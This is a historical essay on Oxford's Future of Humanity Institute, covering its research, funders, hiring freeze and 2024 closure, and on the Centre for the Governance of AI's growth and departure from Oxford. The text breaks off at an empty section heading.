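# Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the AI governance organizations that came out of it

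## The Future of Humanity Institute: its work, its money and its closure

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that operated from 2005 until 16 April 2024. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and directed it. It studied the long-term future of humanity, including the risk that humanity would not survive. At its largest it had about 40 staff. One of its teams became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and many people who passed through FHI later founded, led or funded other organizations concerned with AI governance. AI governance is the study and design of the rules, institutions and norms under which people build and use artificial intelligence. Whether the field grew out of FHI, or FHI was only an early employer in it, depends a good deal on what the institute did, who funded it and how it closed.

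*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the most detailed record of FHI's history, finances and failures. Anders Sandberg had worked there since January 2006, and he warned in the preamble that the account would be neither unbiased nor complete. Other former members contributed to it, but the perspective is his. The funders' own pages mostly confirm his dates and sums, but he is an interested party on the quarrel with the university and on how much of today's AI governance field FHI can take credit for.

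### From human enhancement to AI

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. FHI began with a small share of it. The journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (November 2024) that this share was enough to employ a few people for three years. The institute was administratively part of the Faculty of Philosophy. In its first years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

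Their first major project, ENHANCE, was about the ethics of human enhancement and had little to do with AI. The European Union funded it from 2006 to 2008, and the Oxford researchers worked on the part about improving memory, attention and other mental abilities. Sandberg recalls that the institute sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. During the same period, they also studied existential risk, which few academics then recognized as a topic. This is the risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses its long-term potential. In 2008 Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection on dangers from asteroids to nuclear war, and FHI held a conference on the same theme that included AI among several topics.

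FHI's turn to AI began with a book about existential risks in general, which Bostrom started writing in 2009 and whose chapter on AI kept growing. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI, where participants read an early manuscript. It also hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. The chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised.

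Much of the case for worry rests on two claims that FHI researchers had worked out in papers before the book. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, so intelligence alone does not ensure decent behaviour. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with quite different final goals will tend to find the same intermediate steps useful, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. If both are right, dangerous conduct is likely unless designers take care to prevent it, and they must do so before the system becomes more capable than they are.

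That argument concerns engineering, but FHI's researchers also asked who would take the care, and under what pressures, which led them to governance. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build advanced AI, each able to gain speed by giving up some safety. In their model, competition can push every team to make that trade when the winner takes everything. A technical solution to AI safety would be of limited use if developers in such a race had reason to skip it. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up a programme on these questions, and it grew into the institute's largest team.

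FHI deliberately handed work on to others. Sandberg says it repeatedly picked a neglected topic, showed that research could make progress on it, attracted able people to it and then let it go. He counts founding organizations and helping to direct money towards a new field as ordinary parts of building that field. The later spread of institutes is therefore not a sign that something had gone wrong, at least up to 2020.

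Bostrom hired people on contracts of two or three years because Oxford makes dismissal close to impossible, and the short terms let him take chances on unusual candidates. By Sandberg's rough estimate, FHI offered an extension to about 30% of those it employed. From 2018 the Research Scholars Programme, under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, gave promising young researchers two years at the institute, and a scholarship scheme paid for doctoral students in fields from law to zoology. FHI also hosted interns, summer fellows and academic visitors. By the time its staff peaked at about 40, just before the pandemic, the institute was producing former members much faster than one would expect from its headcount. This turnover alone will make any count of organizations with an FHI alumnus high, regardless of what those people took from their time there.

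### Effective altruism

FHI's history is closely tied to that of effective altruism (EA), a younger movement that tries to find out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and that now directs large sums to reducing risks from AI. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of Ough's (2025) book on people who work to avert catastrophes, traces EA to Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher who was one of Bostrom's first recruits. Ord had taken to heart the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that someone who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child nearby should also give up the price of the coat to save a child far away. In 2009 Ord met a graduate student, now known as William MacAskill, and they started Giving What We Can, whose members give 10% of their earnings to charities they judge effective.

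The EA movement's early concern was global poverty. Ord showed in an influential paper that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who chooses carelessly may lose 99% of the good the money could have done. Such comparisons can also include people not yet born. In a 2003 paper, before FHI existed, Bostrom had argued that if humanity one day spreads through space, so many lives are at stake that every year of delay wastes an enormous amount of possible value, but extinction would waste all of it. He concluded that someone who wants to maximize total welfare should care far more about making survival likely than about making progress fast. The view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority became known as longtermism, and much of the EA movement adopted it.

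EA also influenced FHI. Sandberg credits EA with the institute's habit of choosing research topics by asking where its own contribution would make the greatest difference. FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, jointly ran the Global Priorities Project. In 2021 FHI moved to Trajan House, an office building on the edge of Oxford that it shared with the Centre and similar charities.

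In the summer of 2022, according to Ough, people from Trajan House, including FHI staff, travelled back and forth to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give heavily to longtermist causes. His business collapsed that autumn amid fraud, and the scandal damaged the reputations of everyone associated with him.

### Who paid for it

None of this makes FHI an EA-funded institute from the start. Sandberg gives these sums for its main sources of money:

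| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76m |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m |
| European Research Council | by 2017 | €2m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m |

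The Oxford Martin School, which passed James Martin's gift on to researchers, supplied 60% of the income that Sandberg breaks down for 2005 to 2016. Amlin, a reinsurance company, supplied 20%. It wanted to know whether insurers that rely on the same few catastrophe risk models might fail together. Private donors supplied the remaining 20%.

That breakdown covers only about £4.2 million and leaves out some large grants. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, awarded FHI researchers $1.8 million in its first round of grants in 2015. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reports that Musk donated £1 million for AI research that year. This was probably part of the same money, since Musk had financed that grant round. The European Research Council gave €2 million for a project on making decisions under deep uncertainty. The breakdown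 also omits the EU's funding for ENHANCE.

The scale of funding then changed with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that draws on EA ideas. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, across causes that also include global health and farm animal welfare.

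Its two big grants to FHI total £14.9 million, about three and a half times the £4.2 million in Sandberg's breakdown. The £4.2 million doesn't include the Future of Life and European Research Council grants. The ratio drops to just over two if they are added at roughly the exchange rates of the time.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), the public explanation of its first big grant, put FHI's income at about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants. Open Philanthropy intended £1 million of its own money for reserves, so that FHI could promise people jobs before the next grant came through. It liked the researchers' breadth and their "values aligned with effective altruism", but worried that much of FHI's best work seemed to come from Bostrom, that he gave junior staff little guidance, and that the institute had limited experience of policy analysis and advocacy.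 That inexperience is notable because many policy organizations now include FHI alumni.

Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) announced the 2018 grant as the biggest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, but only £6 million was committed up front. FHI would get the rest as it recruited. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* page for the award, last updated in January 2021, records $12.25 million as committed by then, with the remainder still conditional on hiring. Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant stayed unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process appointments and later stopped them.

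Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI totaling about $20.4 million, including a small one for biosecurity in 2016 and five made after the large 2018 grant. According to its *Future of Humanity Institute* page for a February 2020 grant, a Committee for Effective Altruism Support handled $939,263 for new doctoral posts. Open Philanthropy explained at the time that the same committee also set the size of two grants to the Research Scholars Programme, together worth about £1.3 million.

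The label "EA-funded" fits FHI from 2017 onwards but fits the earlier institute badly. For most of its first decade, FHI relied on an entrepreneur's gift to Oxford, European research funding and money from a reinsurer. The AI governance programme began in 2017 and the Research Scholars Programme in 2018, and Open Philanthropy paid for much of both. The people most likely to carry FHI's work on AI governance elsewhere therefore trained there while a single EA funder was its largest source of money. If the organizations they later founded resemble one another, either their shared training or their shared funder could explain it, and FHI's own accounts are not enough to separate the two explanations. Open Philanthropy also had a link to FHI through Nick Beckstead, who investigated both big grants for the funder and had co-written an FHI report in 2014.

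### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and says it was occasionally eased after negotiation. The fundraising ban cannot have been total, since Open Philanthropy lists a 2021 grant of $3.1 million, made through the university, for the institute's early-career researchers.

Although the hiring freeze was not complete, FHI shrank because its staff were on two- or three-year contracts and it could seldom replace those who left. Part of the 2018 award depended on recruitment, so the freeze also held back money that a donor had already set aside. The governance team moved out of the university in 2021, and by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Sandberg most regrets the loss of the junior researchers, who he writes have gone on to great things elsewhere. The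 institute had always had a policy of releasing mature projects, but many of these researchers left because it could not keep them.

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024 and replaced its website with a short statement in which it blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty.

The university has said very little about the closure. A spokesperson told The Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson acknowledged the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave him was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

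Former staff describe years of obstruction. Sandberg reports that after the donor and the university had both approved one small grant, getting it into FHI's account took 308 emails. Jan Kulveit, who ran a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, found a donor willing to pay to expand it. The university would have had great difficulty accepting the grant, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Several people told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair, Chris Timpson, arrived in 2018.

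Yet most of the evidence against FHI comes from the same people. In a section on failures, Sandberg writes that the institute put too little effort into university politics and its relations with the faculty, misjudged several times how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages, and kept an informal structure long after outgrowing it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator of FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Some of the offences were petty. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook and travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty once found it was paying monthly charges on a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. When Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, he wrote to Bostrom, criticising him for delegating badly, communicating too little with his staff and putting his own research ahead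 of the institute's standing in the university. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to argue to Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was not well received.

These admissions deserve weight because they came from people who admired FHI, even though they hurt its reputation somewhat. The faculty's side is missing. Timpson declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with the statement it had already issued. An outsider's account that relies so heavily on FHI's own people cannot establish whether the faculty was hostile or merely overstretched.

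There were ordinary reasons for strain between FHI and the faculty that housed it. FHI had grown larger than the faculty and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. Dislike of the subject matter seems a weaker explanation, because the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventionally academic centre with related interests, was still operating in the same faculty when Ough wrote in 2024.

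Press coverage has often linked the closure to a scandal over Bostrom. In January 2023 he published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He had learned that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended and investigated him, and in August 2023 told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues, which left FHI without a director while senior staff were looking for ways to save it, including moving it to the Faculty of Physics or leaving Oxford. The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public, but it may have made a rescue harder. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had played any part in the decision to close FHI, and that the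 university told him it had not.

### Four grades of tie

Ough's description of FHI as having "left many children" is too broad, because it covers both a team that moved out of the institute whole and organizations whose founders had only read Bostrom's books. Sandberg concedes that many of FHI's successors are not much like it or pursue other goals. A claim of descent is more useful when it states what passed from FHI to the later organization, and on that basis the ties fall into four grades.

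A *spin-out* is an organization that continues a team which worked inside FHI. The team would not have existed without FHI, and it keeps its people, projects and way of working when it leaves, as FHI's governance team did when it became GovAI.

A *founder link* exists where someone who had worked at FHI or GovAI later started a new organization. FHI may have shaped the founder's ideas and supplied the contacts, or the founder may have been likely to do the same work anyway. The link establishes only where the founder worked, so a claim that FHI influenced the organization needs further evidence, such as a research agenda that began at FHI.

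A *staff link* is a weaker connection, in which some of the early staff or a research programme came from FHI or GovAI, but no founder did. People with other backgrounds decided to create the organization and usually chose its purpose.

A *funder link* consists only of shared donors, offices or ideas. It is not evidence that an organization came out of FHI, because Open Philanthropy has also supported AI governance work by people who never worked there, and Trajan House had tenants that originated elsewhere. If an organization has ties of more than one grade, the strongest determines how closely it is related to FHI.

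Employment matters in these definitions because research institutes also list affiliates, who work elsewhere. FHI called many of them research associates. One was the economist Robin Hanson, a professor at George Mason University in Virginia, who wrote *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulated human brains, while he was an FHI associate. The topic was central to FHI's interests, but another university paid his salary. Employees spend their working days on the institute's projects and among its staff, whereas an affiliation may involve anything from a joint paper to an occasional visit and is easy for both sides to agree to. If someone whose only tie to FHI or GovAI was an affiliation later starts an organization, their main employer deserves at least as much credit, and the case does not count as a founder link.

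## The AI governance team at Yale and Oxford, 2016 to 2021

GovAI is the clearest spin-out from FHI, but some of its work began at Yale University. Allan Dafoe, an assistant professor of political science there, studied why great powers fight and what keeps them at peace. In 2016 he formed the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale. The next year he set up the Governance of AI Program at FHI, and in 2018 it became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Dafoe led the work under all three names, although an early FHI newsletter lists him as the programme's co-director.

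### When and where it began

Sources differ on when and where GovAI was founded. GovAI now says it began at Yale in 2016 and became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, published in 2026, its director, Ben Garfinkel, also puts the founding ten years earlier. The EA Forum Wiki, a reference site of the effective altruism movement, dates the founding to 2018 and places it within FHI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's biography, *Allan Dafoe*, places it at Oxford.

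The 2018 date marks little more than the new name. In its annual report for that year, GovAI explains that it had started calling itself a "Center" partly to signal its past and planned growth. That leaves two possible starting points, Yale in 2016 and FHI in 2017.

FHI's claim to the team is that the group that left the university in 2021 had formed there. The 2018 annual report calls FHI the team's institutional home and mentions Yale only as a place where some affiliates worked, so the Yale founding seems to have gained importance in hindsight. Yale's claim is that Dafoe was already studying AI before FHI had a programme for him to run.

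Dafoe also worked with FHI while he was at Yale. In 2016 he helped to survey AI researchers about the future of their field. FHI supported the survey, some of its researchers co-authored it, and the team thanked Bostrom for inspiring it. When Dafoe spoke at an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017, his host introduced him as a Yale professor and FHI research associate who was helping to build an "AI Politics and Policy Group" at the institute.

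It is fair to call GovAI a spin-out, since the team spent about four years inside FHI before it left. The organization began at Oxford, but its work came partly from elsewhere, because FHI recruited a professor who already had a research project and soon had outside money for it.

### People and money

Most of that money came from Open Philanthropy. In 2017 it recommended two gifts to Yale, totaling $299,320, for research on the global politics of advanced AI. They covered two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, as well as Dafoe's salary, health insurance and relocation for his work at FHI in Oxford. A later gift of £323,646 went to Oxford for the same research. According to Open Philanthropy's grant page, Dafoe was still at Yale when the earlier funds arrived.

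It is less clear who funded the group in 2016. GovAI's history lists no funder for that year. FHI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute supported the survey, but that was only one project. Open Philanthropy was funding Dafoe's research before he left Yale, so it was already involved before FHI had shaped the team. This matters for any comparison of FHI's and Open Philanthropy's influence on the field.

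Besides paying salaries, FHI gave the team an office, operations staff to handle hiring, a scholarship scheme for doctoral students and the standing of an Oxford institute. It also gave Dafoe colleagues who had thought about advanced AI for years, which few political science departments could have offered at the time. Open Philanthropy's large 2018 grant to FHI allowed further hiring. The team raised smaller sums itself, including $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute.

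In 2019, according to GovAI, the team's visitors in Oxford included the economist Anton Korinek and the political scientists Robert Trager and Sarah Kreps. The team also organized public lectures by the security expert Bruce Schneier and by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy. In 2020 it moved its seminars online, where speakers included the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz. Trager returned that year as a visiting senior researcher.

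Dafoe brought the questions and methods of international relations to an institute run largely by philosophers. The two fields fit together well in his Boston talk. He first pointed out that a few enormous wars account for most war deaths, so someone who wants to reduce the harm should study the rare large wars more than the common small ones. He then applied the same reasoning to AI. Bostrom had argued in much the same way about extinction, but Dafoe could add professional knowledge of how states behave under threat.

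He also brought in people who could do empirical work. Baobao Zhang, a doctoral student in political science at Yale, joined the survey team in 2016 and spent the 2017–18 academic year with the group in Oxford, as she recounts in the Future of Life Institute's *Baobao Zhang*. She led the group's research on public opinion, which produced a survey of 2,000 Americans in 2019. Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, came to FHI as a volunteer and at first helped with the lowest-level office tasks, according to Bostrom, whom Sandberg quotes.

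A photograph in Sandberg's history shows Dafoe, Zhang, Flynn and Bostrom at the launch of the programme with Garfinkel, Jade Leung, Roxanne Heston, Tanya Singh and Laura Pomarius. By the end of 2018, Jeffrey Ding, Remco Zwetsloot, Matthijs Maas and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer were also publishing or speaking as members of the team. Several of these people have also been involved in other organizations.

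The core team grew from five full-time researchers in 2018 to seven in 2019 and nine in 2020. This made it FHI's largest team, because the institute let its researchers form their own small groups and had only about 40 staff at its peak. GovAI also counted 16 affiliates and collaborators in 2019 and 21 in 2020, some of them former staff who had moved to new employers.

GovAI's annual reports also list selected work that affiliates did elsewhere. The 2019 list includes OpenAI's announcement of new language models because Miles Brundage, one of its seven authors, was both an OpenAI employee and a GovAI affiliate. The lists are labelled clearly enough, but anyone who counts publications from them will credit the Oxford team with research that other organizations paid for.

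### What the team thought governance was for

FHI had worked on governance before Dafoe arrived. *Racing to the Precipice*, the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, appeared as an FHI technical report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a winner-takes-all race can lead developers to skip safety precautions even if nobody wants a disaster. Suppose two equally able teams each care only about being the one to build a system that works safely. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of success. If only one team skips them, it is certain to finish first, but its system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, so its chance of success is 80% and the careful team's is zero. The careful team therefore does better by skipping precautions too. Each team then has a 40% chance of success, down from 50%, and the world faces a 20%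 risk of disaster that it could have avoided.

The result depends on how much the losing team gets. If it received 70% of the benefits of a safe system, a careful team facing a careful rival could expect 85% of the full value, but only 80% if it skipped precautions. Neither team would gain by being the first to skip them. Agreements can therefore change the incentive to race, at least in principle, and political scientists can help work out how.

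Dafoe took up the problem in *AI Governance* (2018), the document that did most to set out the team's subject. He circulated a first draft in July 2017 and finished version 1.0 in August 2018. He defined the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems. He distinguished it from AI safety, which concerns how engineers build AI, while AI governance concerns the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. He asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory expects to reach superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion, cyber operations or strategy within six to 24 months. He then asked what the laboratory, governments and everyone else should do, and what they would need to have worked out beforehand.

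The agenda splits this task into three clusters of research:

- *The technical landscape* covers what AI may be able to do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe. It includes measuring the inputs to AI progress and forecasting what comes next.
- *AI politics* covers how firms, governments, researchers and the public are likely to act. Its topics run from unemployment, inequality and surveillance within countries to trade, military security and races between states.
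- *AI ideal governance* asks what people should aim for if they could cooperate. It covers shared values, the institutions that might serve them and positive visions of the future.

The clusters depend on one another. A treaty that limits dangerous systems, for instance, needs technical research on what inspectors could detect, political research on whether states would sign, and some idea of what the treaty is meant to protect.

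Dafoe named four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. First, surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship almost impossible to remove. Second, new military advantages could tempt a great power into a preventive war, or a crisis could escalate faster than people can manage. Third, developers could build superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values, which he thought much more likely if they were racing. He cited the FHI model for this point, so at least this idea can be traced from Bostrom's circle into the governance programme. Fourth, competition could gradually force everyone to give up things they value to keep up with rivals.

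All four risks are what economists call negative externalities, harms that fall largely on people other than those who cause them. A company that gambles on a new system bears only a small part of the loss if it fails. Dafoe concluded that the right institutions are plausibly close to necessary and sufficient to deal with these risks.

That is a strong claim, and "sufficient" is the doubtful part. In Boston he had described a conjecture that aligning AI with human values may not be very hard if developers have enough time to test the final system, and may be almost impossible if they do not. If this is right, institutions that give developers that time solve most of the problem. If testing cannot reveal whether a highly capable system is safe, more time helps much less, and good institutions would have to stop people from building such systems at all.

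Dafoe wrote that the agenda focused on extreme risks because it was for readers who give priority to extreme stakes, including many effective altruists. The people he thanked most warmly included Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI), and Bostrom, Ord and others from FHI. So people at the funder and at a leading AI company helped shape the programme's ideas from an early stage.

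Sandberg writes that with the programme and the agenda "the field had a name, a plan, and a home at FHI". Others were already using the name. According to the Knight Foundation (2022), the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative had raised $26 million by 2017. That is more than all the grants Open Philanthropy lists for FHI combined. The initiative's funders included Knight, the Hewlett Foundation, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Luminate, a philanthropic organization founded by the Omidyar Group. Its stated aim was to make automation and machine learning serve fairness, human autonomy and justice, which overlaps with Dafoe's agenda but gives much less weight to catastrophe. FHI can claim to have defined one branch of AI governance, the study of extreme risks from advanced systems. The two branches had some contact, since Zhang and GovAI collaborated on a $250,000 grant from the initiative's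 fund.

### Research shared with other institutions

The two projects that brought the team the most attention were collaborations that began before the programme had fully formed. The first was the survey of AI researchers. Its forerunner at FHI was a questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported on in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Those respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines reached a high, roughly human level of intelligence.

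*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of the researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. They estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a more demanding standard than Müller and Bostrom had used. On average, respondents gave this a 10% chance of happening within nine years and a 50% chance within 45.

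The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Some respondents answered a logically similar question about when machines could take over every human occupation, and they gave a 50% chance of this happening within 122 years. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines to surpass humans in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Answers that vary this much are poor evidence of timing, and Dafoe warned in the agenda that the forecasts were not especially reliable.

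They are better evidence of what people in the field believed. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, while only 12% wanted less. These answers were probably more useful than the dates to a team trying to persuade governments that its subject was respectable. Dafoe told his Boston audience that it is unusual for an industry to put a 5% chance on causing human extinction. He slightly overstated the result, because extinction was only one example of an extremely bad outcome.

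The survey ranked 16th in a list of the most discussed academic papers of 2017. GovAI counts it among its outputs, but the fieldwork ended before the Governance of AI Program existed, and the five authors came from three institutions. Katja Grace, the lead author, had ties to both FHI and AI Impacts, a separate research project on the future of AI, where John Salvatier also worked. Dafoe listed both FHI and Yale as his affiliations, Zhang listed Yale, and Owain Evans listed FHI.

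The second project began with a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the conclusions a year later in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They considered deliberate harm from technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and divided it into threats to digital, physical and political security.

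Their main argument about digital attacks is that AI could reduce the labour they require. An attacker could send the same crude message to a million people and fool very few, or could study one person and write a message likely to deceive them. The second method, called spear phishing, works better but takes a lot of skilled labour. If AI does that labour, an attacker no longer has to choose between reaching many people and deceiving them well. The same argument applies to drones that no longer need a pilot each, and to propaganda that software can tailor to each reader.

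Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and researchers should consider possible misuse when they choose what to work on and how to publish it. AI developers should borrow methods from fields with more experience of misuse, such as computer security, and more kinds of experts should join the discussion. They also proposed studying whether researchers should assess the risks of some work before publishing it, which challenged the field's strong habit of openness.

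*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* left out accidents and races between developers, the dangers that had occupied FHI most. That may have helped it attract authors from so many organizations. Seven of the 26 authors listed FHI as an affiliation, two of whom also listed another university. Four came from Cambridge, three from OpenAI, two from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and two from the security company Endgame. The other eight included people from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Open Philanthropy.

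GovAI describes the report as "incubated and largely prepared by GovAI/FHI". That seems to give Oxford too much credit. The authors are listed in order of contribution, and only Brundage among the first five was at FHI. The other four were Shahar Avin of Cambridge, Jack Clark of OpenAI, Helen Toner of Open Philanthropy and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. FHI hosted the workshop and employed the lead author, but Cambridge and OpenAI also deserve credit for the report.

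The 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* describes how AI companies could let outsiders check their claims. GovAI states that OpenAI researchers led the work, and that only three of the 59 contributing authors were GovAI researchers and six more were affiliates.

### Research from inside the team

FHI has a stronger claim to Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a 2018 report that he wrote alone and that GovAI and FHI published. Ding compared China's AI strategy with its earlier science and technology plans. He then examined how Chinese policy dealt with each of the things needed to develop AI, such as computer hardware, data and talented scientists. He also built an index of national AI potential to measure China's abilities at the time. Sandberg credits him with debunking several widespread misconceptions about US-China competition.

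This was useful to the rest of the agenda because even false beliefs about a rival's strength can drive a race. Someone who overestimates China's lead may accept risks that the facts do not justify. Ding later translated Chinese writing on AI in a weekly newsletter, which had more than 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019. He also testified before the US Congress that year.

The team also developed the windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to give away a substantial part of their profits if they ever capture an extremely large share of the world economy. Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Flynn, Garfinkel, Leung and Dafoe proposed it in a paper published in 2020. By then O'Keefe worked at OpenAI, Cihon at the software company GitHub and Flynn at a Washington research centre, but all three were GovAI affiliates and GovAI had run the project.

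Such a pledge could work as follows, using invented rates. Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, and a company pledges 20% of any annual profits between 1% and 10% of that sum and half of anything above 10%. With profits of $200 billion, the company owes nothing. With $3 trillion, it owes 20% of the $2 trillion above $1 trillion, or $400 billion. With $12 trillion, it owes 20% of $9 trillion and half of the last $2 trillion, a total of $2.8 trillion.

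The promise is attractive because companies make it before they earn the profits. A company that thinks such profits unlikely gives up very little by signing today, while one that already has them would give up a fortune. A widely adopted pledge could also weaken the incentive to race, since developers who lost would still live in a world where the gains were shared.

But the promise, which costs a company little to make, may be hard to enforce when it falls due. A company earning several per cent of the world's income would be hard to defeat in court, and its home government might prefer to keep the money in the country. O'Keefe had warned in a separate 2019 report that the upheaval of a transition to advanced AI could make earlier agreements ineffective or even harmful, and he looked for legal tools that might help them survive it. GovAI credits the proposal with inspiring the Shared Prosperity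 Initiative of the Partnership on AI, a body in which AI companies and nonprofit groups discuss how to develop the technology responsibly.

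## How GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and Effective Ventures in 2024

In November 2021, GovAI left the University of Oxford and became a project of the charity now called Effective Ventures, which held its money and had final authority over it. It became a separate organization only in 2024, although GovAI states on its website that it became an independent nonprofit in 2021. The two departures had different causes, and each changed who could overrule GovAI's director.

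### Why the team left the university

The team explained its departure from Oxford in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, a 2021 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Oxford told the team that GovAI could remain a research centre of the university only if he held both appointments, and that he could not do so. The team then chose to become a nonprofit.

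GovAI had already considered setting up a nonprofit, mainly because it expected much less administrative work and more freedom to try new activities. Most of its members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks by then, so an Oxford centre no longer suited the community it served.

Sandberg gives a different reason in his history of FHI. He writes that the team left to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy's administration, and he does not mention Dafoe's new job.

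Both accounts come from people with a stake in the events. The team wrote at the time about its own decision, and its claim about the dual appointment was specific enough for Oxford to contradict. But the team had good reason to be polite. It named five people from FHI, including Ord and Garfinkel, who would probably help run the new organization once the university approved, and a public complaint about the faculty could have put that approval at risk. Sandberg wrote more than two years later, after the faculty had decided to end FHI, and had no such need for tact. However, his own research lay outside the governance team, and his explanation fits his broader argument that bureaucracy suffocated the institute.

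The bureaucracy seems to have mattered to the team as well as to Sandberg. In GovAI's annual report for 2021, Garfinkel wrote that leaving Oxford had given GovAI more flexibility to hire, raise funds, manage its operations and develop programmes. The faculty had restricted FHI's hiring and fundraising since 2020. During the move, the team raised $3.8 million for the coming years, which would have been difficult under those restrictions.

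Dafoe's move to DeepMind, not bureaucracy, explains the timing, because it forced the team to decide. The freeze had begun the year before, and the team had considered a nonprofit without setting one up.

It is less clear why Oxford lost the whole centre when one professor left, since universities usually replace a departing director. The hiring freeze would have made this hard at FHI, and Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments for people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. That would have included Dafoe's obvious successor, another political scientist. Neither account mentions a search for a successor, so this is an inference, but it would reconcile the two explanations. Dafoe's new job would have determined when the team left, and the faculty's rules would have made leaving easier than replacing him.

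On this reading, GovAI's departure was not a typical case of FHI releasing a mature project. The team's point about its scattered membership comes closest to that explanation, but the team presented it as background, not the cause. Sandberg's account is too strong if he means that the team would have left in 2021 whatever Dafoe did, because neither account establishes that.

The break with FHI was also gradual. Garfinkel was still a research fellow there when GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit with him as acting director. GovAI shared a building, Trajan House, with FHI, and GovAI's new parent organization had its registered office there too.

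### A project of another charity

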